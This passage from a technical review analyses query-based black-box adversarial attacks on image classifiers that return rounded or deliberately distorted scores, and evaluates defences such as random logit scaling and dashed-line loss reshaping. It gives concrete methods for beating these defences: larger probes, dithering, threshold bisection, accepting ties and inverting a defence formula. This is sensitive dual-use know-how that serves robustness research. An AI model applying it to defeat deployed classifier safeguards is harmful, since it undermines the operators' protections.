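White-box research has found a larger weakness in untargeted cross-entropy, but with a different cause. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) explains that when the true class's probability is close to 1, finite precision can round the gradient of cross-entropy to exactly zero. On one CIFAR-10 network the gradient vanished for almost every pixel value, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack effective again. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors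 in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyses these floating-point errors for targeted and untargeted attacks and proposes a rescaled loss that outperformed both cross-entropy and the C&W loss. A black-box attacker who receives rounded probabilities can't rescale the logits before the softmax, as a white-box attacker can, so these findings do not show that a margin loss would make an attack on rounded scores succeed.

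The difference between attack goals also limits what we can learn about Lemma 2 from other experiments. Costa and Pinto (2024) report in *David and Goliath* that integer networks made the gradients estimated by some attacks explode or vanish, but they tested only untargeted attacks. Aithal and Li contrast the two losses for targeted attacks, and the success of their own targeted attacks did not fall even at 2 bits. The corrected algebra is consistent with that result but does not predict it.

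### When the largest rival changes

In a targeted attack, the highest-scoring class other than the target can change during the attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this made the margin loss less efficient for targeted Square Attack, even with exact scores. They hypothesise that the attack works against one class and then another, so the changes to the image tend to cancel out. They saw the effect mainly on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and switched to cross-entropy for targeted attacks. Aithal and Li, by contrast, recommend the margin loss over cross-entropy when scores are rounded.

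Aithal and Li treat a change in the top-scoring rival as harmless, because under small noise the old and new leaders must have almost equal scores. Rounding breaks this assumption. At 3 bits, every score between 0.357 and 0.5 is returned as 3/7, so two rivals can look equal while differing by 0.14. A drop in one rival's score can also leave the margin loss unchanged. Suppose rival A drops from 0.37 to 0.34 while rival B stays at 0.36 and the target rises from 0.22 to 0.24. A's returned score falls from 3/7 to 2/7, but B's is still 3/7, so the highest returned rival score stays the same. The target's returned score doesn't change either, so neither does the loss. It will improve only when B also falls below 0.357 or the target's returned score rises.

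If the service returns rounded logits, Square Attack's targeted cross-entropy changes when any class's logit crosses a rounding threshold, because the loss uses every logit. With a quantisation step of 0.078, a one-step fall in the logit of a non-target class with probability 0.9 lowers the loss by about 0.07, and the same fall for a class with probability 0.001 lowers it by less than 0.0001. An attack that only compares losses can use both changes, so targeted cross-entropy can respond to more threshold crossings than the margin loss does.

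## How coarse scores can still guide a search

Whichever loss the attacker computes, it changes only when a returned score crosses a rounding threshold. Small probes rarely cause a crossing, but a crossing is reliable evidence, because if one picture's rounded score for a class is higher than another's, its true score is higher too. This guarantee does not hold when scores contain random noise, or for a margin loss, which combines two rounded scores. The attacker therefore mainly needs more crossings, and there are several ways to get them, each of which requires more queries or reduces accuracy.

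### Taking larger steps

Suppose the attacker moves the picture along a fixed direction, and let $s(t)$ be the true score at distance $t$. The central-difference estimate of the slope at the current picture is

$$\hat g = \frac{Q(s(h)) - Q(s(-h))}{2h}$$

Two errors affect it. The score may curve between the two query points, which contributes at most $Mh^2/6$, where $M$ bounds the third derivative of $s$. Rounding moves each score by at most $D/2$, so it changes the difference by at most $D$ and the slope by at most $D/(2h)$. Together,

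$$|\hat g - s'(0)| \le \frac{M h^2}{6} + \frac{D}{2h}$$

A smaller step reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where $Mh/3 = D/(2h^2)$, which gives

$$h^* = \left(\frac{3D}{2M}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{error} \le \frac{M h^{*2}}{2} \approx 0.66\, M^{1/3} D^{2/3}$$

This trade-off is well known in derivative-free optimisation, which means minimising a function using only its values. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) proves the same bound for a gradient in $n$ dimensions, with an extra factor of $\sqrt n$. The proof requires only that the error in each value stays below a known limit. The error can be deterministic, so the result covers rounding, where the limit is $D/2$. The general formula in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free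 Optimization* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) leads to the same $h^*$.

For example, if a classifier has two classes and a direction raises the target's log-odds by one per unit of distance, the third derivative of the probability is at most 1/8. The true slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.09 at a probability of 0.1. The last two columns give the error bound as a share of this slope.

| Bits | Best step, in log-odds | Error bound | At probability 0.5 | At probability 0.1 |
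|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.008 | 3% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.054 | 22% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.59 | 0.157 | 63% | 175% |

Going from 8 bits to 2 makes the quantisation step 85 times larger, but the attacker's best step grows only 4.4 times and the error bound 19 times. The actual error can also be well below the bound. In the case where the bound is 175%, the two queries have true scores of 0.35 and 0.02, which round to 0.333 and 0, and the attacker estimates a slope of 0.105 instead of 0.09, an error of about 17%.

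The attacker can read $D$ off the returned scores, since they are all multiples of it, but doesn't know $M$. Shi and colleagues avoid estimating $M$ by testing candidate steps. For a one-sided difference, which compares the current point with a single probe as AutoZOOM does, they compute

$$r = \frac{|f(t+4h) - 4f(t+h) + 3f(t)|}{8\epsilon_f}$$

where $f$ is the returned value and $\epsilon_f$ the limit on its error. If $r$ is below 1.5, errors dominate and the procedure increases $h$; if $r$ is above 6, it reduces $h$. With very few permitted values the test becomes hard to pass. At 2 bits, a steadily rising score passes only if it climbs at least two of the three available steps within a distance $h$.

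*Estimating Derivatives of Noisy Simulations* (Moré and Wild, 2010) gives an example in which a conventional small step fails. They computed the square of a number in a deliberately roundabout way, taking 30 square roots and then squaring 31 times, which left errors of around $5 \times 10^{-7}$. With a step of $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, a common default for functions computed in double precision, the two function values were equal, so the estimated slope was zero. Their formula for the one-sided step is $1.68\sqrt{\epsilon/\mu}$, where $\epsilon$ is the standard deviation of the error and $\mu$ bounds the second derivative. Here it gives about 0.0008, some 55,000 times the default. They also advise choosing a step that is too large rather than too small, because the spread of the squared errors shrinks as the step grows. Their proofs assume that the errors at different points are independent.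 Rounding errors at neighbouring points are not independent, but they obtained accurate slopes from deterministic functions too.

Attackers can apply this by raising the probe size. On the CIFAR-10 network, a probe of 0.001 moved the score by 0.0002 on average. If the change grows in proportion, the score moves by a full quantisation step at a probe size of about 0.02 for 8 bits, 0.33 for 4 bits and 1.7 for 2 bits. When the probe size is the typical change to each pixel value, as in NES, 0.02 is about five brightness steps of an ordinary image file, while 1.7 exceeds the whole range from black to white. Even at sizes well below 1.7, the probe would reach the limits of the pixel range, and the slope would be measured on pictures very different from the current one.

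Larger probes make the gradient estimate worse only beyond the best probe size. Aithal and Li cite this worsening to dismiss larger probes as a countermeasure to random noise, but their own upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, $2L^2\beta^2/\sigma^2$, rises with the square of the probe size $\beta$, so a tenfold larger probe raises the limit a hundredfold.

A steep enough loss also matters. To keep the gradient's relative error below $\theta$, Berahas and colleagues require the true gradient to have a length of at least

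$$\frac{2\sqrt{n}\,(M\epsilon_f^2)^{1/3}}{\theta}$$

and flat regions of the softmax function may fall well short. The condition guarantees an accurate gradient, though, and attacks often succeed without one. The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, for instance, typically needed far fewer queries for its whole search than a single full central difference takes.

Different pixels may also need different steps. *Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions via Quasi-Newton Methods* (Berahas, Byrd and Nocedal, 2018) bases the step on an estimate of the noise, and *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) uses a separate step for each coordinate. For a picture with thousands of pixel values, finding all those steps would take many queries.

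### Averaging over varied inputs

Repeating an identical query to a deterministic service gives no new information, but averaging the scores of slightly different images can recover detail that rounding removes from a single score. Signal engineers call this dithering. They add noise to a signal before rounding it, so that the average of many rounded samples closely follows the original.

To see why, write the true score as $s = kD + r$, where $k$ is a whole number and $0 \le r < D$. Let a random offset shift the score by $w$, with every value between $-D/2$ and $D/2$ equally likely. The rounded score is $(k+1)D$ when $w$ exceeds $D/2 - r$, which happens with probability $r/D$, and $kD$ otherwise. Its average is

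$$kD + D \cdot \frac{r}{D} = kD + r = s$$

The average recovers the score exactly, although no single query returns it.

An attacker can add noise only to the picture, so the method assumes that random changes to the picture shift the score evenly across a quantisation step. The shifts need only be roughly uniform. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a step, the slope of the averaged score is correct to within 1.5%. At a quarter of a step, the slope can be wrong by 60%, depending on where the score lies between thresholds.

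To measure a slope this way, the attacker draws a random offset $v$ and queries $x + v + \beta u$ and $x + v - \beta u$, using the same offset in both. If the true scores differ by $d$, the rounded scores again differ by $D$ with probability $d/D$, so their difference has mean $d$ and variance $dD - d^2$. After $N$ pairs with independent offsets, the mean divided by its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N d}{D - d}}$$

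This signal-to-noise ratio reaches one at $N = D/d - 1$, or about $D/d$ pairs when $d$ is small. The attacker also needs roughly that many pairs, on average, to see one crossing. A ratio of three takes nine times as many pairs.

Sharing the offset within a pair greatly reduces the number of queries needed. With separate offsets, the rounding errors are no longer correlated, and the difference has an average variance of $D^2/3$. The attacker then needs about $D^2/(3d^2)$ pairs, and some of the visible differences will have the wrong sign. The table uses the mean change of 0.0002 on CIFAR-10.

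| Bits | Pairs with a shared offset | Pairs with separate offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 130 |
| 4 | 330 | 37,000 |
| 2 | 1,700 | 930,000 |

These figures are for one direction. NES draws a new direction for every pair and pools the results, so it needs roughly $D/d$ times as many pairs as it would with exact scores to get an equally accurate gradient. If we replace the mean change on CIFAR-10 with the much smaller median, the same formula gives about 130,000 pairs at 8 bits and 11 million at 2 bits.

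The offsets have to be large as well. At 2 bits, half a quantisation step is 0.17, more than 800 times the mean change the probe produces. Noise strong enough to move the score that far may also change what the picture shows, and the attacker would then learn the average slope over many damaged pictures. When the model is confident in its prediction, even strong noise may leave a target's score near zero, without the even spread that the derivation assumes.

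NES already contains a form of dithering, because it estimates the gradient of the average loss over noisy copies of a picture. Ilyas and colleagues express that gradient using only the returned values, so the formula holds even when the loss is a step function. The averaging helps only if the noise is large enough for some copies to reach a threshold. Their label-only attack also averages over random offsets, but it averages a rank instead of a score.

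### Working beside a threshold

A probe that moves the score by 0.0002 rarely changes the returned score, because few pictures have scores that close to a threshold, but the attacker can construct one that does. The attacker starts with two pictures whose true scores are $D$ apart and whose returned scores differ, queries the picture halfway between them, keeps the half of the line on which the returned score changes, and repeats. If the true score changes steadily along the line, $\log_2(D/d)$ queries produce a picture whose true score is within $d$ of the threshold. For the CIFAR-10 mean, that takes 5 queries at 8 bits, 9 at 4 bits and 11 at 2 bits.

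From a picture right at the threshold, every small probe gives an answer: the upper value if the true score rose and the lower value if it fell. The attacker can record this as $y_j = \pm 1$ for each random direction $u_j$ and average:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j\, u_j$$

The result estimates the gradient's direction but not its length, which is enough for an attack that takes steps of fixed size. Using only signs costs surprisingly little. For Gaussian random directions in $n$ dimensions, with $n$ large, the cosine $c$ of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient satisfies approximately

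$$c^2 = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{N}} \ \text{ with signs}, \qquad c^2 = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{n}{N}} \ \text{ with exact slopes}$$

so signs take $\pi/2$ times as many directions, or 57% more, for the same accuracy. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. With 1,000 directions, the cosine would be 0.41 from signs and 0.50 from exact slopes. The number of bits doesn't appear in either formula. Adler's attack on face matchers also exploits thresholds.

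The first threshold can be hard to reach. If the target's score is zero for the original picture and everything near it, small changes won't give the attacker two pictures on either side of a threshold. The attacker can instead start from a photograph of the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues do when a service returns only its top classes. On a line from that photograph to the original, the target's score has to cross every threshold between its two end values. But the photograph is far outside the distortion limit, so the attacker needs more queries to move it towards the original.

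The picture must also be placed accurately near a threshold. If its score is further from the threshold than any probe can move it, every probe returns the same answer. Flatter scores require more halvings to get close enough. Each time the attack moves the picture, it leaves the threshold and has to find another. At 2 bits there are only three thresholds, at log-odds of −1.6, 0 and 1.6. An attacker who estimates a good direction at the first must follow it for 1.6 units of log-odds before the returned score changes again, and the gradient may change direction along the way.

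### Accepting ties

Random-search attacks can gain information from ties indirectly, by accepting changes to the image that leave the returned loss the same. Square Attack rejects ties, so small gains can't add up. Just after a square carries the score past a threshold, the next threshold is almost a full quantisation step away, and a single square has to cover that distance. At 2 bits a full step is 0.333, while the earlier rough estimate for ResNet-50 was 0.02 per move.

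If the attack accepts ties, the true score can wander across the interval. In a simple model, every proposed move changes the true score by 0.02, either towards the next threshold or away from it, and the attack rejects any move back across the threshold it has just passed. Crossing the interval takes $K = 4$ net moves at 4 bits and $K = 17$ at 2 bits. If half of all proposals move the score towards the next threshold, crossing takes $K(K+1)$ proposals on average. This number rises steeply if fewer than half do, because the score then tends to drift backwards.

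| Share of proposals that help | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 306 |
| 40% | 41 | 14,700 |

Under the strict rule, moves of this size would never cross the interval at either precision, so accepting ties is a clear improvement in this model. At 2 bits, however, the number of queries it needs depends heavily on how often a random change helps.

Every image Square Attack proposes stays within the distortion limit, however many ties it accepts. SimBA adds distortion with each accepted step. With a step size of 0.2, a hundred accepted ties would add a change of Euclidean length 2, possibly for no gain, and later steps can't undo it because they all go in other directions.

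Research on evolutionary algorithms, which also keep or discard random changes, shows that neither accepting nor rejecting ties is always better. Jansen and Wegener (2001) compared a simple algorithm that accepts ties with a version that rejects them. They constructed one function on which accepting ties takes polynomial time and rejecting them takes exponential time, and another on which the result is reversed. On the first, the algorithm has to move along a path of constant value to reach better points.

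Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of their random search converges, but the proof assumes a smooth loss and uses a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a search of $T$ iterations. A rounded loss changes in jumps, so it isn't smooth, and smaller steps produce more ties.

### Searching by comparisons alone

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, ask how well any method can minimise a function $f$ if it learns only which of two points has the lower value. The answers may be wrong. In their model, the probability of a correct answer is at least

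$$\frac12 + \min\left\{\delta_0,\ \mu\,|f(y) - f(x)|^{\kappa - 1}\right\}$$

where $\delta_0$, $\mu$ and $\kappa$ describe the source of the answers. With $\kappa = 1$, close comparisons are as reliable as easy ones. With $\kappa = 2$, the answer approaches a coin toss as the two values approach each other, which is what happens when Gaussian noise affects each value.

These limits apply to the error (the height above the minimum) that remains after $T$ comparisons in $n$ dimensions. The constants $c$ differ between entries, and the last column omits logarithmic factors.

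| | No method can guarantee less than | Their algorithm achieves |
|---|---|---|
| $\kappa = 1$ | $c_1 e^{-c_2 T/n}$ | $c_1 e^{-c_2\sqrt{T/n}}$ |
| $\kappa = 2$ | $c\,\sqrt{n/T}$ | $c\,n\sqrt{n/T}$ |

They also show that a method that uses the noisy values themselves cannot guarantee an error below a constant times $\sqrt{n\sigma^2/T}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The dependence on $T$ is the same as for comparisons with $\kappa = 2$, so under this kind of noise, keeping only the order of the values doesn't reduce the rate at which the error falls with the number of queries.

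This is encouraging for an attacker with coarse scores, but the comparison model assumes a better than even chance of a correct answer whenever two values differ. That assumption fails if both values round to the same number, because the attacker can only guess. The algorithm by Jamieson and colleagues overcomes wrong answers by repeating a comparison until the result is sufficiently certain, which doesn't help when every repeat gives the same tie.

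Random offsets can repair this. If both pictures in a comparison share an offset that spreads the score evenly over a rounding interval, the comparison shows the correct order with probability $d/D$. Tossing a coin for each tie gives a correct answer with probability

$$\frac{d}{D} + \frac12\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right) = \frac12 + \frac{d}{2D}$$

which fits the model with $\kappa = 2$ and $\mu = 1/(2D)$. In the lower bound, the error is proportional to $1/\mu$ and hence to $D$, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with $D^2$. From 8 bits to 2, that is a factor of 7,225. Coin tosses waste information, however. An attacker who ignores the ties and uses only the visible differences needs about $D/d$ pairs to find the sign of one difference, instead of a number that grows with $(D/d)^2$.

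Their algorithm also assumes that the search has no boundary, whereas an attack has a distortion limit. The theorems further assume that $f$ is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least $\tau$ and has a single lowest point. Strong convexity would make rounding fairly harmless. Such a function is steep far from its minimum, so ties become common only near the end of the search, and any point whose value rounds to the same number as the minimum lies within $\sqrt{2D/\tau}$ of it. In a targeted attack on a confident classifier, by contrast, the target's softmax score is flattest at the original picture, where the search begins, and steepest around a probability of one half, where the attack has nearly succeeded.

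## Experiments that alter only the returned scores

Aithal and Li ran two finite-difference attacks on rounded scores, and both succeeded at least as often as on exact scores. This is unexpected because, at 2 bits, such an attack on a typical CIFAR-10 image should find no slope and make no progress.

### ZOO and AutoZOOM on rounded scores

Aithal and Li reduced the 32-bit outputs of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to 8, 4 and 2 bits without changing the networks or the inputs. They ran targeted attacks with ZOO and AutoZOOM, using a margin loss for both. The table gives the attack success rates.

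| Data and attack | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ZOO | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ZOO | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 99.89% | 99.89% | 99.89% | 99.89% |

Aithal and Li conclude that rounding does not mitigate the attacks, but their test is narrow. It omits attacks that use cross-entropy, which they expect to fail, and random search. It also leaves out ImageNet, where scores are smallest. Most importantly, they don't give the quantiser's range or the spacing of its permitted values.

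They also give no query counts for the rounded runs, so the attacks may have become much slower without failing. In the noise tests described below, AutoZOOM could run for up to 100,000 iterations, while its successful attacks on the undefended CIFAR-10 network took 164 queries on average. If the same limit applied here, rounding could have made AutoZOOM hundreds of times slower without lowering its success rate. They don't report how much the rounded runs distorted the pictures either. This omission could matter a lot, because random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 made the distortion in ZOO's successful CIFAR-10 pictures about twelve times larger.

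### Figures that do not move

The exact agreement between columns is also odd. A rate of 99.89% matches 899 successes in 900 attempts, and 94.5% matches 189 in 200. If those were the counts, AutoZOOM failed once on CIFAR-10 and 11 times on MNIST at every precision. A few images that resist the attack every time could explain some of this, but Aithal and Li's figures usually vary more from run to run. Without a defence, AutoZOOM's success rate on MNIST was 100% in their noise table and 94.5% in their rounding table. In their test of repeated queries against noise of 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, a hundred repeats did better (58.73%) than a thousand.

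ZOO's results are the hardest to reconcile with a uniform quantiser on the range 0 to 1. Its single-pixel probe is a tenth as long as the random patterns that moved the CIFAR-10 score by 0.0002 on average, so it should move the score by at most about 0.00002. At 2 bits, only about one pair of queries in 17,000 would then show any difference, and ZOO could hardly have reached 100% with so little information.

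The quantiser may have fitted its grid to each output, with the lowest permitted value at the smallest score and the highest at the largest. The attack would then receive the exact leading score at any number of bits, and the margin loss would change with every probe. This would explain why the precision made no difference, but it would not easily explain how the attack found the right target class, because a low target score would still round to the smallest score in the output.

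Another possibility is that the rounding never reached the loss. If the code rounded a copy of the scores, or only the scores it used to check for success, the attack would run as though nothing had changed. That fits three of the four rows. ZOO's rise from 97% to 100% on CIFAR-10 needs a separate cause, such as a different batch of pictures. (The noise table also gives 97% for undefended ZOO, so Aithal and Li may have carried that figure over.)

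Query counts would help decide between these explanations. If the counts were identical at every precision, the rounding almost certainly had no effect on the loss. Without either the counts or a description of the quantiser, the experiment is weak evidence that attacks still work on 2-bit scores.

### Random noise of the same size

Aithal and Li's results for independent Gaussian noise, the defence they mainly study, can be compared with quantisation. If scores are spread evenly over their rounding intervals, the rounding error has a standard deviation of $D/\sqrt{12}$, where $D$ is the quantisation step. This gives 0.0011 at 8 bits, 0.019 at 4 bits and 0.096 at 2 bits. The noise levels below are roughly similar, although 0.01 is only about half the 4-bit figure.

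| Data and attack | No noise | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ZOO | 99.44% | 10.67% | 10.11% | 10.33% |
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 100% | 20.33% | 15.22% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-10, ZOO | 97% | 13.56% | 10.00% | 8.56% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 100% | 31.22% | 19.56% | 16.67% |

Noise about as large as the 8-bit rounding error cut ZOO's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 13.56%, while rounding to 8 bits apparently did not reduce it. Guessing among ten classes would succeed about 10% of the time, as Aithal and Li point out, so the noise left ZOO with almost no useful guidance.

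Random noise should do more harm than rounding error of the same size. Two neighbouring queries have nearly the same rounding error, so most of it cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from the other, but independent noise doesn't cancel. Suppose a probe changes the true score by 0.0002, the mean change on CIFAR-10. With noise of 0.001, every pair of queries shows a difference, but its sign is right only 56% of the time, and a wrong sign makes the attacker move the image the wrong way. With 8-bit rounding, about 5% of pairs show a difference in that one score, always with the right sign. The rest tie, and the attacker leaves the image unchanged.

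The gap between random noise and rounding widens as the scores get coarser. To measure a change of size $d$ with a signal-to-noise ratio of one, an attacker who faces random noise of standard deviation $D/\sqrt{12}$ needs about $D^2/(6d^2)$ pairs. For the CIFAR-10 mean, that is about 64 pairs at the 8-bit level, compared with about 20 for an attacker who faces rounding and dithers with shared offsets. The corresponding figures are about 18,500 and 330 at the 4-bit level, and about 460,000 and 1,700 at the 2-bit level.

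This explains why rounding does less damage, but it doesn't explain why rounding would do no damage at all. ZOO and AutoZOOM add no such offsets. If every probe ties, the attack fails even though no probe points it in the wrong direction.

In a further test in the same table, Aithal and Li added noise proportional to the scores, which multiplies every score by the same factor, such as 1.1. The factor cancels in a difference of logarithms, so the margin loss is unchanged. They also added independent noise with a standard deviation of only $10^{-8}$, and they attribute to it the fall in AutoZOOM's success rate from 99.89% to between 84.89% and 86.78%. Rounding to 8 bits can change a score by nearly 200,000 times that amount, and this error does not cancel, yet the table shows no loss of success from rounding.

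The noise results also suggest that attacks using larger pixel changes would work better against rounded scores, though Aithal and Li did not run SimBA on rounded scores to check. Noise of 0.000001 cut ZOO's success on CIFAR-10 to 20.67%. SimBA, whose pixel changes are much larger, still succeeded in 90.93% of its targeted attacks when the noise was ten times stronger, but in only 21.23% when the noise reached 0.001.

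### Reversing the slope

Several defences change the returned scores on purpose to mislead the attacker while keeping the predicted class. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), Chen and colleagues do this by reshaping the margin loss. They take the difference $L$ between the two largest logits and divide its range into intervals of length $\tau = 6$. Inside each interval, the linear version of the defence returns

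$$L' = a - \alpha\,(L - a), \qquad a = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{L}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac12\right)\tau$$

where $a$ is the midpoint of the interval and $\alpha = 1$. As an attack lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the returned margin rises from 1 to 2, so an attack that accepts only improvements rejects the change.

With $\alpha = -1$, the formula returns the true margin. With $\alpha = 0$, it returns the midpoint for every value in the interval, which amounts to rounding the margin with a quantisation step of 6. Rounding removes the slope within each interval, so it lies halfway between no defence, which keeps the slope, and this defence, which reverses it.

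An attacker who knows that the linear version reverses the slope of the loss can look for changes that raise the returned loss. Chen and colleagues therefore also designed a sine version, in which the returned loss follows a wave around the true one, rising in some places and falling in others.

Two groups defeated the sine version in much the same way. The attack in *Random Logit Scaling* alternates between lowering and raising the loss, switching direction whenever it gets stuck. On a CIFAR-10 network, switching after ten failed attempts increased Square Attack's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%, but successful attacks needed 2,946 queries on average instead of 115. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested their version on ImageNet and then built a defence to withstand it.

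Their defence uses the same intervals of length 6 but cuts each into slices 0.12 wide. Let $B$ be the lower end of the interval and $h = 0.3$. Alternate slices use one of two lines:

$$L'_{\text{high}} = B + h\tau + (1-h)(L - B), \qquad L'_{\text{low}} = B + h\tau - h(L - B)$$

A better picture gets a lower loss on the high line but a higher loss on the low line. The table shows an attack that steadily reduces the true margin.

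| True margin | Rounded to the midpoint | *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, linear | *Dashed Line Defense* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.10 | 3 | 0.90 | 5.37 |
| 5.00 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 4.90 | 3 | 1.10 | 5.23 |
| 4.75 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.38 |

With the dashed lines, a random search accepts the step from 5.10 to 5.00 because the returned loss drops to 0.30. It then rejects every further improvement in the same interval because each one returns a higher loss. Reversing direction does not help for long, since the high and low lines swap roles.

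Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with at most 2,500 queries per picture. They tested four acceptance rules: the ordinary rule, the alternating rule, accepting worse pictures with a fixed probability, and simulated annealing, which accepts worse pictures less often as the search goes on. The table gives accuracy under attack for the ordinary rule and then for whichever rule lowered accuracy most.

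| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% → 1.6% | 3.1% → 3.1% | 15.1% → 15.1% |
| *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, linear | 73.4% → 22.2% | 79.9% → 17.5% | 91.9% → 40.6% |
| *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, sine | 52.4% → 36.8% | 61.7% → 41.5% | 70.5% → 56.3% |
| *Dashed Line Defense* | 72.3% → 60.9% | 76.4% → 66.3% | 91.0% → 81.4% |

The dashed lines hold up best, but these adaptive attacks are not very strong. Simulated annealing was the most effective attack against the new defence, but it is weak in general. WideResNet-50 kept 58.1% accuracy against it with no defence and 60.9% with the defence.

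An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ could also do better than any of the four rules, because the formula is reversible. The high line returns values at least $h\tau = 1.8$ above the bottom of the interval, and the low line returns values at most 1.8 above it. A returned margin of 0.30 must therefore come from the low line, which gives a true margin of $(1.8 - 0.30)/0.3 = 5.0$. The attacker can recover the true margin for every query this way and run the ordinary attack on the results. The linear version of the defence by Chen and colleagues is reversible in the same way. Rounding can't be reversed, because many true margins lead to the same returned value.

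Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary attack on a randomised version of their defence succeeds with probability at most $p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor}$, even with unlimited queries. Here $p$ is the chance of the high line and $\epsilon$ limits how much one step can change the margin. With $p = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is 0.05%. In the experiment, the ordinary attack succeeded against the fixed version on 27.7% of the WideResNet-50 pictures. The theorem assumes small steps and a starting margin of at least 6, conditions that real pictures and Square Attack's large squares often break. It also does not cover an attacker who inverts the formula.

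### Scaling the logits at random

The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a random number $m$, drawn anew for each query, before the softmax. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. But the returned margin now depends on $m$ as well as on the image. If the true margin falls from 3.0 to 2.9 while $m$ rises from 2 to 7, the returned margin rises from 6.0 to 20.3.

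The paper tests several ranges for $m$. With the widest, from 0.5 to 1,000, most outputs reveal little more than the label. If the true margin is 5, for example, most draws scale it to hundreds or thousands, and the softmax function then returns 1 for the leading class and practically 0 for the others.

The paper's calibration figures confirm this. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured over groups of predictions with similar confidence. The CIFAR-10 network was right on 95.53% of test images, so a service that always returned a confidence of 1 would have an error of 0.0447. With the widest range, the measured error was between 0.0447 and 0.0448.

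These results are therefore indirect evidence about extremely coarse scores. The table gives the success rate of untargeted Square Attack with up to 10,000 queries.

| Network | No defence | $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100% | 59.85% | 43.05% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 100% | 34.42% | 21.56% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 59.55% | 48.52% |

On ImageNet, successful attacks against the widest range took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 without the defence. The attack probably succeeded mainly on pictures that the opening stripes or the first few squares could push over the boundary with little help from the scores. If so, rounding the scores to a few values might also limit Square Attack to roughly its easy cases. But random scaling can trap an attack in a way that rounding cannot, because an unusually small $m$ returns an unusually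 low loss that later pictures may be unable to beat even when they are better.

Averaging several answers to the same query weakens the defence. In a separate test with 1,000 iterations, averaging ten answers raised the attack's success rate from 40.48% to 55.48% for the narrow range and from 36.34% to 42.53% for the widest. Averaging recovers little information when nearly every answer is the same pair of 1 and 0.

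For the narrow range, the attacker has a cheaper option. The difference between two log-probabilities is $m$ times the difference between the two original logits, so dividing one such difference by another removes $m$:

$$\frac{\log p_y - \log p_j}{\log p_y - \log p_k} = \frac{z_y - z_j}{z_y - z_k}$$

Here $y$ is the true class, $j$ is the strongest rival and $k$ is any third class. The ratio is zero exactly when $j$ and $y$ have equal probability. Using the ratio requires no repeated queries, but the probabilities must be precise enough to have useful logarithms. Rounding them to a few bits would make the ratio unusable.

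### Turning the gradient aside

For each query, the defence by Javeri and colleagues computes the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel. It then looks for a nearby set of probabilities whose slope points away from the direction that would help the attacker. The total absolute change to the probabilities may not exceed 0.5 before a final rescaling, and the predicted class stays the same. The defence is deterministic, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information.

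When Square Attack's $p = \infty$ version could make up to 1,000 queries per picture, the defence cut its success rate from 99.38% to 30.71% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 97.90% to 33.83% on an ImageNet vision transformer. The sine version of *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* cut the rate on the transformer further, to 26.74%.

The measured change in direction is smaller than the method's aim suggests. Over 100 iterations of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the slope implied by the returned scores differed from the true one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. A direction 27 degrees off still leads downhill. For very small random steps, Javeri and colleagues' theorem implies that such an angle makes about 15% of accept-or-reject decisions wrong. That error rate alone seems too low to explain the fall in success from 99% to 31%. But Square Attack takes large steps, and a single misleadingly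 low score can stop a search that only accepts improvements.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on the transformer. Averaging ten queries succeeded on 24.04% of pictures, and alternating between lowering and raising the loss succeeded on 30.12%. Both did worse than the ordinary attack, which succeeded on 33.83%, so neither exploited the defence. But alternating raised the success rate against the sine defence from 26.74% to 40.53%. An attack designed for the gradient defence might do better than either.

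Fu and colleagues, Javeri and colleagues, and *Random Logit Scaling* all compare their methods with various noise defences and with *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, but none lists rounding as a baseline. Their results therefore cannot show whether deliberately misleading scores protect a network better than coarse ones.

### The cost to honest users

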